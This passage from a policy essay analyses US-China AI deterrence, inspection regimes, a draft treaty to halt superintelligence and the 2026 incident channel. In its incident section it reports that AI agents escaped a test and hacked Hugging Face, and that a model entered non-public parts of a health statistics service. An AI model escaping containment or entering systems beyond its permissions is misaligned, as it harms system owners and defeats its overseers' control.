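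These comparisons leave out how much a government must give up to stay well clear of a red line in AI. A government loses little by staying well clear of attacking a power grid or sending jets across a border. But ordinary commercial progress in AI leads toward the uncertain line, so a government would have to give up that progress to keep its distance. The legal comparison is also weak because it relies on courts to decide what was reasonable, and two rival governments have no such court. If the red line were vague, the threatened state would learn where it was by being attacked.

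Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in data centers. Outsiders could monitor either one more easily, but drawing the line there would delay some of AI's benefits. Hendrycks and Khoja are open to earlier lines with wider safety margins, once inspections make them enforceable.

Because the threats depend on inspections, the argument may be circular. A state is supposed to gain access by threatening to attack if its rival crosses a line, but Abecassis points out that it may be unable to tell whether the rival has crossed it until it has access. The state could avoid this problem by making a threat unrelated to dangerous AI, which he likens to blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that espionage can support the first threats and inspections can take over later. This may be feasible, since Delaney doubts that American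 projects will be secure enough to stop China from following their technical progress. But the regime would then be most dangerous in its early years, when the threats would rest on the kind of intelligence that the RAND critics distrust most.

### Whether the penalty is large enough

Even a clear line deters a rival only if the rival stands to lose more than it gains by crossing it. Abecassis uses the standard distinction between deterrence by denial, which persuades a rival that its project will fail, and deterrence by punishment, which threatens harm beyond the project. Specialists generally regard denial as more stable, but he doubts that sabotage can achieve it. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of those it could have reached, and AI hardware is more varied and has many more owners. In the tabletop exercises he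 knows of, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other covertly and both kept developing AI, only more slowly. He had not seen even physical strikes halt development, though he concedes that the sample is small.

A delay is a weak penalty if the prize is permanent dominance. To deter a determined builder, the other side might have to threaten wider attacks, and the regime would then lose the stability that denial was meant to provide. The RAND critics reach a similar conclusion by arguing that a state loses its program whether it halts or goes ahead and is attacked, so it may as well try.

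Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM would be useful even against a rival that refused to stop. Threats tied to a recursion would push the rival toward less dangerous methods, and it would have to divert money from research to protection. If it pressed on regardless, other states would have ample evidence of its intentions before they considered anything more drastic. These benefits are real, and the slower pace would give leaders more time to decide, but they are smaller than the benefit originally claimed for MAIM, which was that states would not make the bid at all. In Fearon's terms, Hendrycks and Khoja are defending a threat that makes B more willing to wait while A continues.

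Delaney estimates a 70 percent chance that China would expect to be left almost powerless if only the United States had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that China would respond with attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is about 25 percent. He treats whether the resulting standoff could last for years as a separate question, and thinks the answer depends mainly on verification, because without it each side would feel pressure to break out first. So even if inspections need a threat to get started, the threat will not stay stable for long without inspections.

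### Whether a threat opens sites or closes them

Supporters of warnings without threats expect a government to reveal its activities when it wants to correct a rival's mistaken fear. Hendrycks and Khoja think it will need more pressure than that. A government threatened with sabotage can let others inspect its AI project, or it can bury, disperse and guard its computers. Protecting the computers would slow it down in the race and, in Hendrycks and Khoja's view, confirm its hostile intentions, so they expect openness to be the better option.

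Their critics see strong reasons to choose protection. Wildeford and Delaney say the United States might do this by promising massive retaliation for any sabotage, hardening its sites and making its progress hard to judge. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without firm agreement on red lines. A defender of MAIM, commenting on their article, agreed that these would be attractive ways to subvert the regime and could imagine other states treating them as an act of war.

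Mazarr recommends a gentler version, in which both governments formally pledge not to attack each other's AI progress while the United States conceals, disperses and hardens parts of its own AI infrastructure. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, also favor a more resilient AI ecosystem and draw on the Cold War for their model. In Mazarr's reading, peace in that period rested on forces that could survive a first strike, so neither side could profit by attacking. In Fearon's model, resilience has a drawback. The harder a project is to stop, the lower p becomes, and a rival that truly expects to lose everything when the project succeeds may decide it has to fight before then. Mazarr answers that progress will be too gradual and uneven to create such a moment.

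Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM should build data centers in remote places and stop short of the strictest cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what happens inside. Those who want the United States to race ahead instead should harden the sites and learn to spread training across many of them.

Hendrycks and Khoja chose Iran as their analogy, and its history offers evidence for both sides. In 2015, under heavy sanctions and with the threat of force in the background, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program and intrusive inspections. By then it had also built an enrichment plant inside a mountain. After Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with international inspectors within weeks.

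## The case that warnings do not remove the motive to strike

Supporters of both warnings and deterrence expect notices and inspections to calm a nervous rival, which works if the rival has mistaken a commercial training run for a bid for dominance. If the rival's fear is accurate, an honest notice confirms it and leaves Fearon's commitment problem unsolved.

Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a state racing to superintelligence runs a serious risk of great-power war unless its adversaries do not grasp what superintelligence would mean, cannot see the project, or believe they can win the race themselves. They doubt that anyone could hide a project of that size. Notification would remove any remaining secrecy, and it might alert a government that had paid little attention. If the notices also showed that the builder was far ahead, its rivals would stop believing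 they could win.

### When better information leads to more strikes

An example with invented numbers shows how a warning can either strengthen or weaken the motive to strike. A state thinks there is a probability q that a rival's project is dangerous. If a dangerous project succeeds, the state suffers a loss L. If the state strikes first, it suffers a loss C from retaliation, diplomatic damage and the risk of a wider war. It strikes when q × L is greater than C. With L = 100 and C = 30, it strikes when q is above 0.3.

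If q is 0.4, a state without further information expects to lose 40 by waiting and 30 by striking, so it always strikes, and 60 percent of the projects it hits are harmless. Perfect notification would spare those projects. If q is 0.2, the uninformed state expects to lose only 20 by waiting, so it never strikes. Perfect notification would lead it to strike the 20 percent of projects that are dangerous.

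Real notices and inspections would sometimes be wrong. The last column of the table is for a check that is right nine times in ten, for both dangerous and harmless projects. The state then does best to strike whenever the check indicates danger. All figures are shares of all projects.

| Initial suspicion | No information | Perfect notification | Check that is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
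| q = 0.4 | Strikes 100%, including 60% that are harmless | Strikes 40%, all dangerous | Strikes 42%, including 6% that are harmless |
| q = 0.2 | Strikes none | Strikes 20%, all dangerous | Strikes 26%, including 8% that are harmless |

If a state is already suspicious enough to strike, even an imperfect check prevents most of its mistaken attacks. But if the state would otherwise have waited, the same check leads it to make some mistaken attacks.

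The example also suggests that a builder would want to notify a suspicious rival, because notification cuts the chance of an attack from 100 to 40 percent. If the rival is relaxed, notification raises the chance from zero to 20 percent, which gives the builder a reason to refuse. The rival is better off with the information in both cases.

Whether warnings would help therefore depends on how suspicious governments already are, and writers disagree about that. Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of Kreps and colleagues, thinks the main danger is a long period of ambiguity before AGI arrives, when states may misjudge each other's capabilities and intentions. She thinks a faster and more transparent race might be more stable. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction for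 now, and think this complacency may make preventive war less likely. They think an attack would become especially likely if a rival's leading AIs were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion. A notice triggered by the automation of AI research would provide evidence of that.

When almost all projects are harmless, accurate notices would add very few strikes. They would add more as dangerous projects become more common, which is also when governments are most likely to demand notices.

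The cost of striking, C, may matter more than any of this. If the threat of nuclear retaliation raised C above 100, the state would not strike even if it knew the project was dangerous, and notification could do no harm. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China and the United States going to war over activity that looks harmless. But they think either might accept a danger of nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, and they point to American conduct in the Cuban missile crisis as a precedent.

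### What talks could change before the deadline

A notice also gives the two governments time to bargain. Suppose the rival now knows that the project is dangerous, and will lose 100 if it waits and 30 if it strikes. The builder wants to keep its data centers, so it might offer to share the economic benefits, give the rival access to the finished model, or leave out the abilities the rival fears most. If the offer cut what the rival loses by waiting from 100 to 25, the rival would do better to wait.

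The builder would have to keep most of these promises after the balance of power had shifted, when it could break them safely. Suppose the rival thinks the builder will keep its word with probability p, and expects to lose the full 100 if it does not. The rival's expected loss from waiting is then 25p + 100(1 − p). That is less than 30 only if p is above about 93 percent, and few governments trust a competitor that much.

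Mueller, also writing in Kreps and colleagues, observes that rewards tend to work best when the benefits are continuous and depend on good behavior. But a builder with a decisive advantage would no longer need its rival's good behavior and could stop providing the benefits. Concessions the builder makes before the run are safer for the rival. The builder could shrink the run, hand over technology immediately, or let the rival's experts remove a capability before training ends. These are also a bigger sacrifice for the builder, because it cannot take them back.

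*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could persuade adversaries that it would not use advanced AI to trample them. It suggests that a modest gain in their confidence might be enough to keep them from starting a preventive war. In the example, a modest gain would be enough for a rival that was already 90 percent confident in the builder's promise, but not for one that was only 50 percent confident. Mueller warns that reputations change slowly and that foreign audiences focus on whatever confirms their suspicions. He also points out that sharing technology and being open about its development can make a rival better able to attack.

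Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might one day help countries make binding commitments. That would be little help to a government deciding whether to let a rival build AGI in the first place.

### A ban in place of a warning

If neither notices nor promises can remove a well-founded fear of superintelligence, governments could still agree not to build it. Scher and colleagues published a draft treaty for this purpose in November 2025. They expect the builder of a superintelligence to lose control of it, so even a sincere promise would not reassure them. They compare the danger of a single superintelligence, built by a country outside the agreement, to that of a mass thermonuclear exchange.

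MIRI's *Summary* of the draft says that states which recognize this danger may have a motive to attack one another's projects, and that the agreement is meant to offer them workable alternatives. It does so mainly by limiting what anyone may train. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of existing models above 10²³. Before a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the government responsible must give the treaty's technical body the training code, access to the data and an estimate of the compute. This notice is closer to an application, which the rival may refuse, because American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both agree in writing before the run starts. The technical body can also halt the run later if the model shows worrying abilities.

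The ceiling is low compared with existing training runs. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train V3, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers could still run those models for customers, and the technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

The limit of 16 H100s for clusters outside monitored sites is meant to make this ceiling enforceable. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so someone cheating with a small unmonitored cluster could not make much progress in a reasonable time. Each government would have 120 days to find its larger clusters, move them into declared facilities and register them, and would update the register at least every 90 days. Companies could keep ownership of their chips.

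Since algorithmic progress would steadily weaken these limits, the draft also restricts research into better general-purpose training methods and more efficient AI chips. Governments would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and auditors inside the riskiest organizations. These checks would be far more intrusive than any warning arrangement.

The ban deals with the commitment problem only if a state that breaks it cannot build superintelligence before others respond. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could pass the 10²⁴ limit in under three hours. But passing it would not produce superintelligence, and a run a thousand times larger would take the same site almost four months. Because the limit is so low, inspectors on site could detect a violation long before the most dangerous stage. Scher and colleagues concede that leaving so many chips in existence might still give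 others too little time to respond. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild, but the world would lose the services that existing AI provides.

### Inspections, disputes and the use of force

A government that suspects a hidden project can request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a particular site. Once the Executive Council approves, the host must grant access within 24 hours. Until then, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Both the host and the requesting government must accept the inspectors. The draft limits these inspections to 20 per country each year.

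The weak point is that the council must approve inspections by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote to stop it. Disputes would face the same problem, because a formal finding against either country would need that country's consent. Scher and colleagues expect both governments to keep relying on their own intelligence agencies, and the technical body would pass them everything it learned.

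The draft authorizes cyber and military attacks, which it calls protective actions, only if there is credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence in violation of the agreement. MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had proposed something similar in *Time* in 2023. According to MIRI's Abecassis, Yudkowsky wanted the members of an international moratorium to be willing to destroy a rogue data center from the air.

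The draft adds some safeguards. Sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council should normally come before an attack. The attacking state must publicly explain which activities and sites it is targeting and what would make it stop, and it may not use the action as a pretext for seizing territory or changing a government. The council reviews the action afterwards. In return, the other parties promise not to treat a measured action as aggression and not to retaliate. The rules also cover countries that never joined, but those countries would have made no such promise and could retaliate.

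In the strike example, the promise not to retaliate lowers C, which makes a state willing to strike on weaker suspicion. If C fell from 30 to 10, a state would strike at any suspicion above 10 percent instead of 30 percent. Scher and colleagues hope that the threat of force will deter violations, so that nobody has to use force. But for that to work, the inspections would have to keep suspicion very low, and the consensus rule could prevent them from doing so in the case that matters most, a dispute between the council's two founding members.

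The draft is stronger on withdrawal. A state must give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and use that time to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. A state that cooperated would therefore leave without the means to exploit its departure. Any state that left would still be open to attack if it tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues admit that penalties did not stop North Korea from leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continuing its weapons program. They mention safeguards that negotiators could add, such as mutual kill switches in data centers or chips that stop working unless several governments renew their licenses.

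### What the ban would cost, and whether states would accept it

Scher and colleagues acknowledge the drawbacks of a halt, which might have to last for decades. The world would forgo useful AI abilities, the halt would hurt companies and financial markets, and the United States would give up its technological lead. Inspectors might leak secrets. Governments could abuse the powers they would need to track chips and researchers, although Scher and colleagues think an uncontrolled race carries a greater authoritarian risk, since it could leave the most powerful technology in the hands of ten people or fewer. They also say that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

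The obvious objection is that neither superpower would agree to this. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to stop. Rendall and colleagues report that the American position had not softened by September 2026, when President Trump declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A president who believes that is unlikely to let Chinese inspectors veto American training runs. Rendall and colleagues do not think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence, but it might still refuse to open its data centers to American inspectors.

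Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in their chapter in Kreps and colleagues, doubt that traditional arms control can work for AI. Military and civilian systems are often so alike that inspectors would need access to a country's military and economic secrets to tell them apart. Vaynman and Volpe would rather see a cartel of leading states and companies enforce standards that make military AI recognizable. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the draft, Scher also acknowledges that dangerous AI work is hard to distinguish from benign work.

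Supporters answer that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify the sacrifice, and that leaders would act if they understood the risk. MIRI adds that policies often lack political support until events suddenly create it, and suggests that a near miss or a public movement could do so here. This is plausible if governments come to fear losing control of AI, which threatens the builder as well. It is much less plausible if they fear only each other's dominance, because the leading state would then be giving up its chance at dominance while the trailing state gained security and gave up little. Whether the United States accepts therefore depends on whether it comes to see its own most advanced projects as a danger to itself.

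That change of mind might come too late. Scher and colleagues warn that once developers have trained a model that can automate much of AI research, limiting training will no longer be enough, and governments will also have to control how people run existing models. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of AI speeding up its own development may already be visible, given how much AI engineering now depends on coding agents.

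### Warnings as a step toward limits

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to accept the whole agreement at once. In the first stage of their hypothetical path, the American and Chinese heads of state would jointly renounce certain uses of AI and promise not to be first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, including power grids and hospitals. Both countries would also begin to track chips and AI research, and would fund work on verification. The secure channels and advance notices of major training runs would come in the second stage. Governments would then negotiate binding limits and test the inspection methods before the agreement took effect. In the later stages, the halt would be used to solve the safety problems and eventually to build superintelligence safely.

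*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, advises against this gradual approach of taking smaller steps first. It argues that the situation is already out of hand and may not become much clearer before it is too late.

The strike example suggests another problem with the gradual path. In the second stage, the United States and China would tell each other about major training runs without having agreed to limit them. A government that learned of a dangerous run could object over the secure channel, but the other side would have no duty to stop. If the first government had suspected little until then, the notice would have made a strike more likely. Negotiators could reduce this risk by agreeing, before notices begin, on the conditions under which either side must pause a run.

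## The case for a narrow incident line, and what the United States and China have agreed

Notices of dangerous training runs can give a rival that was not worried a reason to attack, so a government may refuse to send them. Governments using an incident channel would instead report something that had already gone wrong and that neither wanted, so they would not have to limit their AI projects, admit inspectors or trust each other very far. The United States and China agreed to create such a channel in September 2026, but they have said little in public about how it will work.

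### Accidents that look like attacks

When an AI system fails, the people it harms may think someone attacked them. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) mentions false warnings and unintended cyber operations. Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security studies center at Tsinghua University in Beijing, fears that distrustful governments will have too little time and information to recognize an accident, and will retaliate.

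*Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. The agents had escaped during a test, and Xiao notes that a model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain them. If they had broken into a Chinese power company instead, officials in Beijing would have seen a large intrusion from American computers. An early message explaining that the agents had escaped from a company's test might have persuaded Beijing to wait.

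A government that had ordered the intrusion could send the same message as a cover story, so on Fearon's account Beijing should discount it. Technical details would make the message more believable, because an attacker that told its victim how to lock the agents out would usually be giving up its own attack. An attacker that had already taken what it wanted might not mind, however.

### Proposals for a dialogue and a channel

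Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, have proposed both a forum for regular talks and a line for urgent messages. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, give the forum four functions:

- developing shared definitions and categories of AI risks and incidents
- routinely sharing information about risks, incidents and domestic rules
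- setting up procedures for notifying each other of incidents
- consulting after an incident and reviewing what happened

Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two countries' armed forces hold talks on safety at sea. They conclude from such precedents that US-Chinese dialogues can last if meetings are regular, their scope stays narrow and both sides see some value in attending. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups of technical officials, company representatives and cybersecurity specialists. The fourth function somewhat resembles a consultation period, but the talks would follow an incident, and neither side would promise not to attack in the meantime.

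A second proposal, Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, concerns the line for urgent messages. They find the existing lines too slow, since the one between the two defense ministries requires 48 hours' notice for a call. The lines also lack staff who could interpret a technical report, and the two governments have no shared procedures for AI incidents. The lines have also tended to fail during political disputes.

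Elmgren and Koh want a voluntary channel that carries only factual, technical information and requires neither side to act after a message. Civilian agencies would run it, because political quarrels tend to disrupt military contacts first. Officials would also use it for routine exchanges between emergencies, so that it works when they need it. Only the United States and China would take part, since they lead in frontier AI and a small group is easier to coordinate.

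An incident, in their definition, is a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, misuse, compromise or unexpected behavior endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. This is a high threshold, and the Hugging Face hack might not have met it. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) describes a June 2026 episode in which an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. That episode probably would not have met the threshold either. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. A high threshold spares officials a stream of trivial alerts, but they would also rarely send a real one, which makes the routine exchanges more important.

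Elmgren and Koh leave clearly adversarial incidents, those attributed to a state, to other mechanisms. In the first hours of a crisis, however, it may be unclear whether a state was responsible. Officials could presumably use the channel while the cause was uncertain, but they could not use it to argue about blame.

American officials may worry that China will demand concessions for taking part, as it has with earlier arrangements. Elmgren and Koh answer that a government that expects to need the channel itself has little reason to withhold cooperation to win concessions. They see signs that both governments are becoming more worried. Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities, and the Trump administration then issued an executive order on the oversight of frontier models. China's 2025 emergency response plan lists AI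 security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

### Technical exchange without bargaining

Officials on both ends of the line would need to understand each other's reports. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), published by the Brookings Institution on 14 July, proposes building that understanding through regular meetings of government experts. The experts would compare ways of testing models before release and of making them safer. The agenda would cover cyberattacks, help with building biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could cripple infrastructure. It would exclude export controls, pressure on China to restrict its open-source models, and Chinese access to American models.

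Under MacCarthy and Schonander's proposal, neither government would make its adoption of a safety measure conditional on the other doing the same. They therefore reject the hope of Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, that the talks might constrain Chinese AI development and, more modestly, American capabilities. They also think it is too early for the analyst Paul Triolo's idea of a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines. Their model is the 2024 statement in which Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Diplomats negotiated the timing and setting of that announcement, but each government held the policy for its own reasons.

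Talks of this kind are easy to start and hard for either side to use as leverage. But a state that fears its rival's project needs the rival to give up something it wants, and neither government does that if each does only what it would have done anyway. MacCarthy and Schonander allow for red lines later, after the exchanges have built a minimum of trust.

### What Chinese experts want

Chinese specialists outside government mostly favor a similarly narrow start. Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua, told Lim and Kok that a notification system would not require strategic trust, because it rests on vulnerabilities the two countries share. He wants designated contacts, emergency procedures and a way to classify incidents, so that officials can establish facts and intentions early in a crisis. An essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank, warns that loss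 of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises, among others, and argues that only China and the United States can lead an effective response.

*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports incident reporting, crisis communication and early warning, but says China would not accept rules or risk assessments that Washington alone had defined. The two countries might therefore have to negotiate even what counts as an "incident". Cai also wants developing countries to help govern AI, which is hard to reconcile with an incident line between only Washington and Beijing.

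Xiao criticizes the United States for wanting to discuss shared risks while treating Chinese AI development as a strategic threat. She also criticizes China for not publishing a clear agenda, which lets the United States shape the discussion. She asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a meeting.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first intergovernmental talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later accounts differ about what went wrong. MacCarthy and Schonander blame a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese political officials, which turned the discussion toward trade and politics. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes the delegates on both sides as generalists and says the channel did not continue after the change of US administration. Both accounts support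 sending senior officials and engineers together. The main result of this period was the nuclear statement Biden and Xi made in Lima later that year.

Presidents Trump and Xi revived the idea at their summit in Beijing on 13–15 May 2026. China's Foreign Ministry announced that the two governments would set up a dialogue on AI, but Washington issued no parallel statement. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a narrower effort to keep powerful models away from terrorists and other non-state actors. He expected talks within four to eight weeks. In early September, Xiao wrote that the two countries had not held an official conversation on AI in more than two years.

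On 20 September Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. Twelve days earlier, US agencies had accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to train their models on the outputs of American ones, an accusation China rejected. Bessent nevertheless told reporters that the two governments had established the dialogue. He said the United States had also proposed a system for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he did not explain how it would work.

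Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. On the last day, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reported that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. A few hours later, the White House announced the dialogue and the incident channel in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its version, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), on 26 September.

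The two announcements match almost word for word on AI, as the quotations in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) show. The main difference is that the American text refers to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", using Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout, although the White House said the two leaders had agreed on Trump's term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Trump uses "superintelligence" to mean AI in general, but an official who took the word literally could argue that no incident had ever qualified for the channel. The texts also differ slightly on the next exchange, which the White House expected "by November" and China "in November".

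The Chinese text adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026), Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told the Associated Press that such working-level steps suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized".

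Bessent gave more detail in a speech in New York on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he wanted the dialogue to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. EconoTimes notes that China's public summary did not list these subjects.

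On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips. This was the kind of step Xiao had advised against, but the meeting went ahead. Bessent said afterwards the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this would work. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned against regulation that could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control.

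It is unclear whether the AI dialogue held its November exchange or whether the incident channel is operating. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed in Shenzhen to map out an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability". Such a plan could supply the missing details. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne identifies tariff cuts and the trade truce as the unfinished business for that meeting.

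### What the announcements cover

The public statements establish that the channel is for incidents and that either government may use it, but very little else. The table compares the statements with what Elmgren and Koh recommend.

| Question | The two governments' public statements | Elmgren and Koh's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers an alert? | A "serious" incident, without criteria | An AI failure or misuse that endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response |
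| Who staffs the line? | No agency named | Possibly the State Department and China's Foreign Ministry, with technical agencies |
| What must follow an alert? | No stated duty | No duty |
| Does it cover planned training runs? | No mention | No |
| Does it cover declared sites? | No mention | No |
| Must either side refrain from attack? | No such promise | No |

According to EconoTimes, Bessent spoke of each government swiftly notifying the other of a serious incident involving its own models, which narrows the first answer a little. That would cover an American laboratory's runaway agents, but probably not a Chinese complaint that someone had sabotaged a data center. It is unclear whether a government would have to report an accident that stayed inside a laboratory, or a theft of model weights.

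*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) pointed out these gaps as soon as the White House published its text. Christopher LaRoche has since argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria for sending a notice and a shared understanding of how to respond, one side could still mistake a technical event for an attack. Suppose Washington reports runaway agents and Beijing hears nothing more for a day. Beijing may wonder whether the Americans have solved the problem, have lost control of it or are hiding something. A duty to send updates every few hours would help, and would not require either side to limit its AI.

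The planned exchange on testing models before release comes closest to advance notice. American experts might explain how they check a new model for hacking ability, but the announcements don't require them to reveal when or where the next model will start training.

### Who would send and receive a warning

An alert is useful only if the person who receives it understands it and can quickly reach someone with the power to act. Neither government has an agency that clearly meets both conditions. Asia Society calls this the "expertise-authority gap" and considers it a more immediate obstacle than mistrust.

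On the American side, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has the most expertise in testing frontier models. Leading developers voluntarily let it evaluate their systems, but it cannot block a release. Its political position is also weak. The White House forced out its new director in April 2026 after four days in the job because he had worked for Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told the center to pause publication of its evaluations.

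Other agencies have more authority but fit the task less well. The National Security Agency has influence and AI expertise, but as an intelligence organization it is an awkward partner for Chinese officials. The Office of the National Cyber Director focuses on defending networks, which is only part of the problem. Bessent leads the talks because they grew out of the trade negotiations, but the Treasury has little experience with AI and his staff is small. The Energy Department has run classified tests of Anthropic's models for nuclear risks since 2024, so its experts would be useful if an incident involved nuclear weapons knowledge.

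China's responsibilities are just as scattered. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, oversees security assessments of AI models. The ministries of foreign affairs, industry, science and state security also have a stake, as do the armed forces. According to Asia Society, none of these bodies has a clear mandate to evaluate the risks of frontier AI.

Elmgren and Koh would pair a diplomatic ministry with a technical agency in each capital. The State Department, which already runs the American end of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, could work with CAISI. China's Foreign Ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, which is close to the top leadership and could pass an alert to specialists without sending it up the political hierarchy first. Xiao suggests starting with designated emergency contacts in the relevant agencies and creating a more formal arrangement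 later. Her approach would be quicker to set up, but several contacts might each receive only part of the information, with nobody responsible for replying.

The first people to notice an AI accident will often work for a company. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore who spoke to Lim and Kok, considers the absence of the private sector a serious omission. If an American developer discovers that its agents have entered Chinese networks, it must inform its own government, which must warn Beijing, which must warn the Chinese companies at risk. California's 15-day reporting deadline is far too long for this. The June 2026 executive order encourages but does not require developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release, and the tests focus on hacking ability. Elmgren and Koh acknowledge that domestic reporting is underdeveloped in both countries, but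 they would set up the channel anyway because waiting for mature systems could take too long.

### A first step, or a different problem

An incident channel is meant to keep a government from mistaking an accident for an attack. A government considering a preventive strike fears what a rival's project will do if it succeeds, and it would learn little about the project's goals from a report of a malfunction.

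Some reports would make the fear worse. If Washington told Beijing that an American model had escaped its test environment, Beijing would have new evidence that the builder could lose control, and q in the strike example would rise. A government that expects this reaction may keep quiet about an accident that harmed nobody abroad, since a voluntary channel does not require it to report. It has less reason to hide an accident that is already damaging foreign networks, because the victims can see the damage and may assume the worst. The channel is therefore likely to carry reports of visible, cross-border accidents but not of near misses inside laboratories, which reveal more about a project's dangers.

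The channel could help prevent a strike in retaliation for suspected sabotage. If a Chinese data center failed suddenly during a training run, Beijing might blame the United States and prepare to respond in kind. A quick question from Beijing and a credible denial from Washington could give engineers time to look for an ordinary fault. For this to work, the two governments would have to accept questions as well as reports, and discuss who was responsible, a subject Elmgren and Koh would keep off the line. Such questions may fit better under the planned military memorandum.

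Supporters hope the channel will grow. Elmgren and Koh want its scope to be expandable, and Scher and colleagues describe a path that pairs secure channels with notices of training runs. The channel's staff, equipment and shared vocabulary would be useful for those notices, but the political bargain would be harder to extend. Governments can accept an incident channel because it doesn't require them to disclose anything about their unreleased models or their plans, and notice of a training run would reveal something about both.

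One possible next step is advance notice of tests that could spill across borders, such as a trial of many autonomous agents with hacking tools. The Hugging Face hack began in a test. Governments could justify such notices as accident prevention, and giving them would provide practice in announcing AI activity beforehand. Without an addition like this, the agreed channel would mainly reduce the risk of retaliation for accidents. A government that feared a rival's AI project would succeed would have no more information about it than before, and no new reason to delay a strike.

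## What missile-launch notification has achieved

From notice of a training run, a rival would learn about an AI project before anything had gone wrong. The closest precedent is announcing missile tests, which the United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to do in 1971. Washington and Moscow have continued to do so through the war in Ukraine. These announcements have probably helped governments recognize harmless launches, but nothing in the public record shows that a notice ever led a government to tolerate a weapon it would otherwise have attacked.

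### How a launch notice works

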